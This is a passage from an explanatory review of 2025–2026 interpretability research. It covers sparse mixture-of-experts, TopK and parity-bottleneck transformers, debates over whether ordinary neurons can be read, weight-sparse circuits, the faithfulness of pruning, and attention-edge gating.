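An ordinary mixture of experts, designed only for efficiency, achieved nearly all of MoE-X's gain in coverage. Adding ReLU alone further raised the reconstruction score from 0.734 to 0.829. The special router, the most elaborate part of MoE-X, added another 0.011.

Yang and colleagues also trained language models on web text. The small MoE-X has eight experts, uses 180 million parameters per token and reached a perplexity of 19.4 on one test set, compared with 22.8 for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. They describe this as better than GPT-2, but MoE-X uses 45% more parameters per token and stores many more. The ordinary mixture of experts is the better baseline, and it had lower perplexity than MoE-X in five of eight comparisons. Across the eight, MoE-X's perplexity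 ranged from 4% lower to 9% higher.

A language model, rather than human judges, assessed how readable the neurons were. It wrote a description of each of 1,000 neurons, then used only that description to predict which texts would activate the neuron. The small MoE-X scored as well as GPT-2 with a sparse autoencoder, and a larger MoE-X with 555 million active parameters scored higher. Replacing GPT-2's real activity with the sparse autoencoder's approximation made its predictions much worse, raising perplexity from 22.8 to 31.6.

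Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, studied mixture-of-experts language models that were not designed to be readable. They found that neurons inside experts were consistently less polysemantic than those in dense layers, and that the gap widened when the router used a smaller share of the experts. Whole experts specialised in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, rather than broad subjects such as biology. Since mixtures of experts are now the dominant design for large language models, this much readability requires nothing extra.

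### A fixed number of active neurons

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, impose sparsity much more strictly. After ReLU, their MLP layers keep the K largest values and set all the others to zero:

MLP(x) = W_out TopK(ReLU(W_in x))

Korznikov and colleagues' main model has five layers and represents each token with 256 numbers. Each MLP layer is 32 times as wide, with 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight are active for any token. The layer's output is exactly the sum of those neurons' vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's value. Unlike in SoLU, no later normalisation step scales small values back up, because the gate has removed them. They trained the model on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by a language model.

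They scored 100 neurons much as Yang and colleagues did. A language model described each neuron and then classified 20 new examples, half of which activated the neuron, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Width (multiple of the list) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 1 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 4 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 32 | 0.667 |
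| Sparse, eight active neurons | 32 | 0.866 |

Korznikov and colleagues report that the sparse model scores 43% higher than the dense model with the same loss. The relative gain is larger when measured from the level of guessing, which the sparse model exceeds by 0.366 and the dense model by 0.105. The third row shows that width alone explains little of the gain.

The sparse model needs eight times as many neurons to match the dense model's loss. The layer must compute all 8,192 values before its gate can pick eight, so it still does the full multiplication by W_in. Even on hardware that skips every zero afterwards, it would do about four times as much arithmetic as the dense layer that gives the same loss.

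By training 35 models of different widths and sparsity levels, Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width and K is the number of active neurons. According to the formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 would raise the loss by about 3%, and a layer about 2.3 times as wide would make up for it. Korznikov and colleagues see this as a sign that highly sparse transformers might not have to sacrifice performance at larger scales. The formula is rough, however. For the main model it predicts a loss of 1.44, while the real figure was 1.466, and that error is more than half the predicted effect of changing K from 64 to 8. There is also a limit to widening. At a width of 64 with eight active neurons, 23% of the neurons almost never fired.

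Because few neurons are active, the circuits are small. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons are enough to keep 95% of that probability with all the others set to zero. Deleting those eleven instead leaves about 20% of it. One of them responds to a character's hunger, and forcing it to a strongly negative value makes "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of 50 neurons or fewer reached the 95% level, and the median size was 12. These circuits contain only MLP neurons. The attention layers that carry "hungry" to the end of the sentence still run in full, and the circuits do not explain them.

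Korznikov and colleagues also used the model to study superposition. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the model's sparse layers, which had 8,192. The typical dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined body parts, time expressions and two other unrelated patterns. This shows that compressing many clear features into fewer neurons can produce polysemantic neurons in a network trained on real sentences. The experiment leaves open whether ordinary training does the same, because the dense layer was trained to copy features that sparsity had already created.

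### Directions fixed before training

Wide sparse layers run into the memory bottleneck that Dehghani and colleagues described. Even a feature that matters for only one token in a million needs its vector fetched from memory. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) avoid this with the ParityTransformer, which calculates each feature's direction from the feature's number instead of storing the vector.

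The calculation uses parity, which is whether a count is odd or even. Feature 5 is 101 in binary. For every coordinate of the direction, a small fixed table picks out some of the binary digits. If it picks the first two, 1 and 0, they contain one 1, which is odd, so the coordinate is negative. If it picks the first and third, they contain two 1s, so the coordinate is positive. All coordinates have the same size, 1/√d, where d is the length of the token's list. With a suitable table, any two features have directions that are nearly at right angles:

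|dot product of two directions| ≤ 2/√d + 1/d

For d = 2,048, that limit is about 0.045, where identical directions would give 1. (An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, suggested the kind of table that guarantees this.)

Mack and colleagues place a bottleneck built from these directions before every MLP layer. For each token it works as follows:

1. It scores a first group of features by how strongly the token's list points along their directions, and keeps the strongest.
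2. Each of these has a fixed set of "children" among the remaining features. The bottleneck scores only the children of the features it kept and again keeps the strongest. A model can have two or three such levels.
3. It adds up the chosen directions, each multiplied by its score, rescales the sum to the length of the original list and passes it to the MLP.

The directions stay fixed during training, so the rest of the network has to learn to place useful information along them. The hypothesis is that almost any large set of nearly perpendicular directions will acquire readable meanings this way. Researchers have to find names for these meanings after training, whereas a concept bottleneck starts with named concepts and trains the network to fit them. Most directions needed two names, because positive and negative scores usually went with unrelated concepts. Mack and colleagues count the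 two signs as separate features.

They trained models with 203 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text. They report that these models do at least as well as a dense model plus a sparse autoencoder at identifying a known property of the text from a few features. They also report better results for steering the model's output, making targeted changes to its behaviour, and avoiding a fault in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one that should also apply.

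The dense baselines are models with almost the same loss, and they needed far less text to get there.

| | Parity, 1.3 billion | Dense, 1.3 billion | Parity, 203 million | Dense, 203 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 20 billion | 3.0 billion | 20 billion | 2.1 billion |
| Loss | 2.808 | 2.828 | 3.133 | 3.135 |
| HellaSwag accuracy | 38.5% | 37.0% | 36.0% | 34.6% |
| LAMBADA accuracy | 31.1% | 29.3% | 23.3% | 22.9% |

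HellaSwag and LAMBADA test whether a model can complete a passage sensibly. Mack and colleagues conclude that parity models match or beat dense ones on every measure, but that holds only for the versions in the table. A second large version, with extra training terms meant to sharpen its features, scored 26.4% on LAMBADA. A dense model trained on the same 20 billion tokens would presumably have beaten them all. Mack and colleagues estimate that at 1.3 billion parameters, a parity model costs 8 to 14 times as much to train as a dense model of similar ability. The extra text accounts for a factor of nearly seven, and slower processing of each token accounts for the rest.

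### Ordinary neurons, examined again

All these designs assume that neurons in ordinary networks are too tangled to read. In 2026 several groups reported that they mostly aren't.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, from January, attributes part of the earlier pessimism to measuring in the wrong place. Researchers had often compared sparse autoencoders with an MLP layer's outputs, after W_out has mixed all the neurons' vectors. Circuits made of the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of those outputs. When the paper also used a better method for estimating each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for near-perfect sufficiency and necessity scores on subject-verb agreement. Circuits made from autoencoder features are about the same size.

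The same paper traces how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. From 257 influential neurons, the researchers hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing one "say a capital" neuron made it answer with the state instead of its capital in most of 50 such questions. But the researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

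In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the superposition hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He returned to InceptionV1, an image network in which he and others had once found almost no readable neurons in the last layer. He retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, and found the same in versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as all cars, rather than for unrelated mixtures.

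If he is right, the unreadable neurons were a symptom of poor learning, and making a network readable need not make it perform worse. That would contradict what SoLU's early results seemed to show. He also withdraws a famous example he had helped publish, in which a car feature appeared to be spread over neurons for dogs. The network was supposedly storing the feature there for later use, but he now says that no later neuron reads that combination.

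Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as Mack and colleagues do with their features. He argues that many apparent mixtures are offshoots of one original meaning. For example, one neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training and then "do it yourself". A 2023 project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

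In November 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues) reported systematic measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text is seldom about the subject described. In a harder test, the model predicted a neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with these predictions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

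Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program, examined what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This result doesn't rule out that a neuron could contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another.

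In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used ordinary neurons to detect harmful text and to steer a model's behaviour. The neurons they selected detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

### Whether built-in sparsity is worth its cost

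The strongest reply to these findings concerns weak activations, which also caused trouble for SoLU. Cammarata's 90% depends on how weak an activation one includes, and Tigges and colleagues say that neurons are easiest to describe when they fire strongly. Removing the weaker activations raises the loss by 2.9%. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, a change of about 0.01 in loss corresponded to a 5% change in model size. By that measure, for a loss of around 2, a 2.9% increase is like using a model a quarter smaller. The conversion is crude because the models are so different, but it suggests that the activations people can't yet interpret in an ordinary network contribute noticeably to its performance. The TopK model has no activations below the threshold, because the gate has already removed them and the network has learned to perform without them.

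One model is also not enough to show that ordinary networks are sparse. After the Goodfire papers, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token if their loss may rise by the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other dense families, though only by a factor of 1.4 in one of them. Even Goodfire's own model needs 12% to 18% of its active neurons, depending on how they are ranked, when the count includes an expert that processes every token. Someone following one prediction has to deal with the number of neurons, not the share. The TopK model uses at most 40 MLP neurons per token across its five layers, but it can only write children's stories.

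The same study casts some doubt on whether experts are as readable as they appear. A neuron in an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends there. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering program instead of the router made neurons look almost as selective. Much of their apparent clarity therefore came from the sorting. A neuron in an expert is still easier to describe in use, but a full explanation must also cover how the router sorts tokens.

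The neurons in Korznikov and colleagues' dense models scored only 0.57 to 0.67, which is harder to reconcile with Goodfire's findings. But these models had five layers and fairly few neurons, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions from some examples. Goodfire used agents that could run experiments on a far larger network. The difference is probably due partly to the networks and partly to the effort put into describing them.

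Built-in sparsity is still useful for testing other methods, because researchers know in advance which units the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of their model, with the correct number of dictionary entries and active features. On average, the cosine similarity between each true neuron vector and the closest dictionary entry was only 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect match. An autoencoder trained on an ordinary network could be just as inaccurate, and researchers would not notice because they would have no true vectors to compare it with.

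Spending 8 to 14 times as much on training is much harder to justify for a model that people will use. Mack and colleagues show that the parity model's features compare well with those of a sparse autoencoder, which would have been the right baseline in 2022. The more important comparison now is with a dense model trained on the same budget, which would be more capable and, if the 2026 studies hold up, would also have largely readable neurons. Unless sparse models allow better complete explanations of their behaviour, and not just better descriptions of single units, the sparsity that mixtures of experts provide at no extra cost looks like the better option.

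Complete explanations also need more than sparse activations. Every neuron in the TopK model still computes a weighted sum of all 256 numbers in a token's list, so a reader can know that a neuron responds to hunger without knowing how the network recognises hunger. Setting most of the weights to zero as well addresses that problem directly, but has even greater drawbacks.

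## Transformers trained with almost all weights at zero (2025 to 2026)

Gao and colleagues, the OpenAI team that traced the bracket-counting circuit, trained language models with nearly all weights at exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, calls it a "very ambitious bet".

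### Training and pruning

The models resemble GPT-2. Most have eight layers and represent each token with 2,048 numbers, and they were trained on up to 35 billion tokens of Python code written by larger OpenAI models. After every training step, the program keeps only the weights farthest from zero in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix can keep two of the weights 0.9, −0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the last two become zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update moves it farther from zero than one of the kept weights. Training begins with all the weights in use and gradually reduces the number kept, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

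Activations are also mildly sparse, with a quarter of the values staying nonzero in most places in the network. The models also have one dense table that adds to each logit a score based only on the latest token. The table records which token usually follows which, so this information doesn't need to be stored in the sparse weights. It bypasses the sparse layers but is easy to interpret.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks about Python, each a choice between two continuations. In one, the model has to end a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set, which calls for ".add", or a string, which calls for "+=". For each task, they pruned the model to a small circuit that could still do it. The circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a single number inside the network, such as a neuron's output or one position in a token's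 list (a channel), and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Pruning works as follows:

1. Every node gets a mask value between −1 and 1. Nodes with positive values work normally. The others always output their average value over the training text, which is called mean ablation.
2. An optimiser adjusts the mask values, but not the model's weights, to minimise the error on the task + a constant × the number of nodes kept.
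3. A search finds how many nodes the circuit needs to reach a fixed target loss.
4. A last step rescales and shifts the circuit's logits, because pruning tends to leave the probabilities badly calibrated.

The same mask applies to every prompt, so it gives one explanation for the whole task rather than for a single sentence. Gao and colleagues ran 256 pruning attempts for each combination of model and task to find good settings. Searching this thoroughly produces very small circuits, but it also increases the chance of finding one that does the task differently from the full model.

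The researchers preferred mean ablation to swapping activity between two paired prompts, a common alternative. In the task with sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping would never reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name.

### Closing a string

The clearest result is the circuit for quotation marks, with 12 nodes and 9 edges. Besides the values that the layer averages, its attention step uses queries and keys. The latest token has a query, each earlier token has a key, and the attention weight on an earlier token grows with the product of the two. The circuit works in four steps:

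1. Single and double quotation marks activate different channels in the token's list.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer combine these channels. One detects a quotation mark of either kind. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. Much later, in an attention layer, the detector supplies the keys and the classifier supplies the values. The latest token attends to the opening mark and receives its type.
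4. That value raises the logit of the matching closing mark and lowers the other.

Suppose four ordinary tokens follow a double opening quotation mark. With invented attention scores of 5 for the mark and 0 for the other tokens, softmax gives the mark a weight of 148.4 ÷ 152.4 = 0.97. If the classifier's value is 1 at a double mark, −1 at a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the latest token receives 0.97, which favours a double closing mark. It would receive −0.97 if the opening mark were single.

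According to OpenAI, these few connections are enough to do the task when the rest of the model is removed, and the model fails when only they are deleted. The whole circuit can be drawn on a whiteboard, which is rare for a mechanism that a language model learned.

The drawing treats the query as a constant, although the model computes it from the text. Gao and colleagues tested this simplification by fixing the query at one value on all kinds of code, not just strings. The simplification is good but not exact, since the loss rose by 0.000026 per token, about 18% of the 0.000147 rise when they removed the attention head's output completely.

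### Counting brackets

In the bracket counter, an attention head writes the averaged "open bracket" signal to a single channel. A later attention layer turns that average into a signal for nested lists, and the last MLP layer converts the signal into logits.

Long lists can cause errors because the model averages over tokens. In an example with invented numbers, each open bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the model treats a list as nested if the average is above 0.05. After 30 tokens, a flat list has one open bracket and an average of 0.033, while a nested list has two and an average of 0.067, so the model gets both right. But a nested list with 60 tokens also averages 0.033, so the model closes it with a single bracket. Gao and colleagues found that the strength of this effect tracked the value in that one channel.

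The same reasoning suggests that a stray open bracket in a code comment before a flat list could cause the opposite mistake. If the text is 35 tokens long, the average is 2 ÷ 35 = 0.057, and the list looks nested. An attack with a misleading comment did fool the model. Very long lists also fooled dense models of similar ability, so these models may count brackets in a similar way, although another mechanism could have the same weakness.

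The explanation is less complete than the one for quotation marks. It covers six channels with 283 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues left out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with 1,217 edges, because these mostly seemed to amplify or pass on signals that the six channels already carried. To test this, they replaced some of the omitted parts with simple linear copies. This did roughly a fifth as much damage as deleting the parts, so the copies capture most, but not all, of what the parts do.

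The explanation is again partial for the variable that holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines it. When the name appears later, a second head uses it to find that place and fetch the type. This circuit uses seven attention channels with 100 edges. Gao and colleagues say people would probably struggle to trace either of these two circuits without examples made for the task. Even in sparse models, some concepts are spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

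### Smaller circuits and their price

The 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models is a count of edges, which can mislead because a model with few weights has few edges to count. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) took a normally trained image transformer, set 70% or 90% of its weights to zero and retrained it to recover some accuracy. The circuits for recognising a class then contained about three or nine times fewer weights, but only because the whole network had fewer. They still needed 15.6% to 15.9% of the network's nodes, slightly more than the 15.0% in the dense network.

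Zhang removed weights after ordinary training, while Gao and colleagues trained the network with few weights from the start. Sparse training may lead a network to organise its computation differently, as Zhang suggests, but counting edges alone can't show that it does. A later replication counted nodes, which is a better test.

Making the weights sparser without changing the model's size produces smaller circuits but a higher loss. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves this tradeoff. Training for longer lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits larger, so it doesn't improve the tradeoff.

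The sparsest model is not the easiest to read by every measure. Gao and colleagues tried replacing each node in a circuit with a switch that has only two values. If the circuit still works, a reader needs to know only whether each node is on or off, not how strongly. Nodes were easier to replace in models with more nonzero weights, even though those models had larger circuits. Some nodes could never be replaced this way, such as the bracket counter, which needs different values for no list, a flat list and a nested list.

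The price is the 100 to 1,000 times more compute that sparse models need. It may seem odd that a network with a thousandth of its weights is so slow. There are several reasons:

- **Larger networks.** A sparse model needs many more neurons than a dense one to reach the same loss.
- **Chips built for dense blocks.** An H100, a common AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion elsewhere. Scattered weights can't use the fast units efficiently. Skipping the zeros therefore became faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.
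- **Dense training steps.** A zero weight can return, so the program must calculate how every weight should change, including those at zero. The optimiser also stores running averages for all of them.
- **Wasted neurons.** Many neurons stop responding to anything during training, although the program reserves at least four nonzero weights for each.

Better software could help with some of this, and Gao and colleagues did not use the fastest methods they found because these were hard to combine with training. But they argue that even special hardware could not make up the whole difference, since such hardware would need space for wiring between arbitrary pairs of numbers. They doubt that anyone will train a leading model this way. Their goal is a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3 (2020), and the mechanisms found in it might also appear in larger models.

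Gao and colleagues say in the 2026 conference version of their paper that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge. GPT-3, by comparison, has 175 billion weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes both the size limit and the compute cost as unsolved.

### Bridges to ordinary models

If the readable models are too expensive to use, they might still explain the cheap ones. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model alongside a finished dense model with the same number of layers. Between each pair of matching layers they placed a bridge, which translates the dense model's activity into the sparse model's and back. Besides the usual loss, training penalised three things:

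- the difference between translated and actual activity at each layer
- changes in the prediction when the dense model computes the first layers and the sparse model finishes the job
- changes in the prediction when the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes

A person can then find a readable node in the sparse model, alter it and use the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. For the quotation-mark task, the researchers chose a channel that separates single from double marks. They gave the models a string that began with a double mark and measured how the channel's value would differ if the mark were single. Translating this difference through the bridge and adding it to the dense model's activity sharply raised that model's probability of closing with a single mark.

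In their other example, Python code continues on a new line after "return True" but needs a colon after "while True". Altering a channel that distinguishes the two kinds of line made the dense model more likely to write a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

These two examples, in four-layer models with nodes that the researchers picked by hand, show that a direction found in the sparse model can influence the dense one in the expected way. But they don't show that the dense model computes the answer by the same steps, because adding a suitable vector can change an output even if the model normally computes it differently. The method also requires a new sparse model for every dense one. To save compute, Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models only on a narrow and important kind of text, such as examples of deception or refusal.

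A cheaper approach does without the second model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from a trained dense matrix W and look for two sparse matrices whose product is nearly the same:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A, with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The layer is the sum of these units, so researchers can delete one without disturbing the others. Fitting A and B requires a small sample of text or none. Circuits made of these units needed fewer connections to reach the same loss than circuits from methods that train a replacement for the layer, and fitting A and B used less than 1% as much data.

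Yan and colleagues applied the method to single matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters. They replaced all the attention and MLP matrices at once only in GPT-2 Small, where the small errors added up and the factors needed further training. The units have sparse connections, but this doesn't guarantee that a person can say what a unit does. Still, the method starts with the model people want to explain, which removes the main practical objection to sparse training.

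### Circuits that the full model doesn't use

In early 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's Fellows Program repeated the work with simple English stories and posted the results on the forum LessWrong. On two of three tasks, the sparse models needed fewer nodes than a dense model to reach the same task loss. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models needed fewer, and the difference was smaller. Because these are differences in the number of nodes, they can't be a side effect of having fewer edges. The circuits also looked sensible to a reader.

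The researcher then checked whether the circuits were faithful to the model. In the simplest task, the model is given a phrase such as "when Rita went home," and has to continue with "she" rather than "he". A circuit of about 10 nodes could do this. The researcher then changed the task so that the correct answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. No model had learned this nonsensical rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy.

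The weights in these circuits come from the model, but choosing which nodes to delete is itself a form of training. With thousands of nodes available, the optimiser can find a few whose remaining effects happen to combine into the desired rule. A small circuit that does a task therefore doesn't prove that the model does it that way. Circuit size is still somewhat informative, since the nonsense task needed three times as many nodes as the real one.

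Other checks found the same problem on real tasks. In the full model, one attention head attended from the last word to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every word. It still worked because the only values left were large for names and almost zero elsewhere. A reader of the pruned circuit would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need to find the name, even though this head does so in the full model.

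Some nodes changed their meaning after pruning. One was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the pruned circuit. Another distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned circuit, so it could not have been what made the full model write a question mark. Labels that people attach to nodes in a pruned circuit may therefore be wrong for the full model.

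The strongest evidence comes from sentences with two people, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The training examples for pruning always paired a man with a woman. Two rules then work equally well:

- choose the pronoun that matches the first name
- choose the pronoun that doesn't match the second name

Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The full model was right for 89% of mixed pairs and 81% of same-gender pairs, so it can't have relied on the second rule. The researcher ran pruning 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs produced a circuit that did well on mixed pairs. Many of these circuits used the wrong rule, giving the correct pronoun a probability near zero for same-gender pairs.

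One cause is normalisation, which divides a token's list by its overall size before a layer uses it. Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.1 to the correct answer and the list has a size of 10. After division, the signal is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. If pruning leaves only two of those nodes and the list's size falls to 1, the signal is still 0.2 ÷ 1 = 0.2, so a tenth of the nodes appears to produce the full signal. When the researcher kept dividing by the original size, circuits became much larger. They also generalised better to same-gender pairs in the larger sparse model, but worse in the smaller one.

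In the replication, the researcher set deleted nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. The researcher later suspected that averages might have been more faithful, although the pronoun circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes.

### Is pruning or sparse training at fault?

These failures concern the method for extracting circuits and, as the researcher acknowledges, provide little evidence about whether sparse training makes a network more understandable. Zhang found the same problem in a dense image network. A circuit pruned to treat pictures of an unrelated class as the target class did so with 92.9% accuracy on new pictures, using 19% of the nodes. When the labels were random, so that there was no rule to learn, accuracy stayed near chance. Pruning can therefore produce a rule that the network never used, whether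 or not its weights are sparse.

But the two questions are hard to separate in practice, because the main evidence for sparse training is that pruning finds smaller circuits in sparse models. If pruning finds misleadingly small circuits more easily in one kind of network than in the other, the comparison is biased. There is some sign of this in image networks. When Zhang stopped normalisation from amplifying the surviving signals, circuits in the dense network lost 22.6 points of accuracy, while those in the sparsest network lost 11.3. A fair comparison could put the advantage of sparse training above or below 16.

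The evidence for the bracket-counting circuit is stronger than for most of these circuits because it correctly predicted new mistakes by the full model. A circuit with the wrong pronoun rule would have failed such a test, since it predicts errors on same-gender pairs that the full model doesn't make.

Researchers have proposed several ways to make pruning more faithful:

- **Copy the model, including its mistakes.** Zhang trains a circuit to reproduce the model's own decisions instead of the correct answers. A rule that the model doesn't follow then earns no reward, though the result still depends on which examples the optimiser sees.
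- **Limit normalisation.** Keeping the original scale stops a few nodes from standing in for many. Zhang found that fixing it exactly made training unstable and instead allows the division to use a larger number than in the full model, but never a smaller one.
- **Vary the deletions.** A commenter on the replication suggested deleting random subsets of the unimportant nodes, or subsets chosen to do as much harm as possible. If a circuit works only because the deleted nodes cancel one another out, deleting some of them will expose it.
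- **Test the explanation itself.** In causal scrubbing, researchers replace a node with its value from any other text that should mean the same to the model, and replace supposedly irrelevant nodes with their values from random text. Performance should not change in either case.

Causal scrubbing is the strictest of these tests, and Gao and colleagues say their circuits don't fully pass it. They argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, but the nonsense task suggests that deletion tests can have this effect, at least when they set the deleted parts to zero.

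Researchers need better faithfulness scores as well as better pruning. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size on 14 tasks and found that the usual scores sometimes ranked the worse circuit higher. In those cases, for one method of finding circuits, choosing the higher-scoring circuit made results on new examples worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points. Until someone repeats the comparison of sparse and dense models with a stricter method, the claim that sparse models have simpler circuits is plausible but not settled.

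### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did not use pruning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, they asked whether a person could describe when a single weight matters, on any text and not just on a chosen task.

They set one weight in an MLP layer to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A separate language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at what the passages had in common. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' Python model, the best guess was that the current token is "import" or "from".

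To score a guess, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed the weight everywhere except where the function applied:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only there − normal loss) ÷ (loss without the weight − normal loss)

A recovery of 1 means that the weight matters only in the places the function picks out. They then did the reverse, keeping the weight everywhere except in those places, and called the result the inverse. It should be near 0. The score is

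score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

and a weight passes at 0.75 or more. The function may apply to at most half of all tokens, since one that always applied would have a perfect recovery but tell nobody anything. For the "import" weight, recovery was 100% and the inverse was 0%.

They tested the sparse Python model, the sparse and dense story models from the replication, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. The figures are percentages of the nonzero weights they sampled. The last column includes only weights that passed reliably across ten new samples of text.

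| Model | Text used for the guess | New text | Ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Stories, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Stories, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The sparse models' relative advantage grows as the test gets stricter. The two story models make the fairest comparison because they share a design and a training text. The share of robustly interpretable weights is about six times as large in the sparse one. The ranking stayed the same whichever of four language models wrote the guesses, although the percentages varied by up to 30 points.

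Part of the gap arises because a dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, so removing one usually has a tiny effect that is hard to distinguish from noise. This doesn't make the result wrong, since a weight with no measurable role of its own is also of little use to someone trying to understand the network. But the test measures how concentrated a network's computation is, as well as how meaningful each weight is.

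A neuron's individual weights can be more informative than a label for the whole neuron. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights have separate functions, such as recognising numbers with one, two or three digits. In the sparse story model, a neuron that seems to detect verbs of speaking has weights that raise its value for "said" and "whispered" and others that lower it for "thought" and "believed".

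Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also count the zeros, which are trivial to explain, and conclude that people can interpret the great majority of the parameters in sparse models. This is true but overstates the method's success, because setting more weights to zero raises that share. Among the weights that do something, at least 85% failed the strict test. Some of them may have a clear role that a short function can't express. One weight in a circuit for closing strings scored −0.98 when the function could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use the preceding eight. A weight whose role depends on much earlier text would still have failed.

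A description that passes also identifies only when a weight matters. A reader who knows that a weight acts on "import" and "from" still doesn't know what it contributes to the prediction, or how its effect combines with those of the thousands of other weights.

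## Removing attention edges from trained language models (2025 to 2026)

Weight-sparse training requires a new and expensive model. Florent Draye, Anson Lei and colleagues instead start from a trained language model and remove most of its attention edges, the connections through which one token passes information to another. They published the method in December 2025 for models with up to about one billion parameters, and a 2026 revision extended it to OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion. They say the method makes attention sparse "without sacrificing performance".

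A transformer's attention layer contains several attention heads, each with its own attention weights. In every head, softmax gives each token a positive weight on itself and on all earlier tokens. On a 512-token input, each head therefore uses 131,328 edges.

### A gate on every edge

The method gives each edge a gate that is either open or closed. The gate comes from *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024), a transformer that predicts how objects in a scene will move. Two billiard balls affect each other only when they are about to collide, so the network should connect them only then. Ordinary attention doesn't reliably reveal such connections, because it can use the relevant ball as long as that ball's attention weight isn't zero, and it can give irrelevant balls larger weights.

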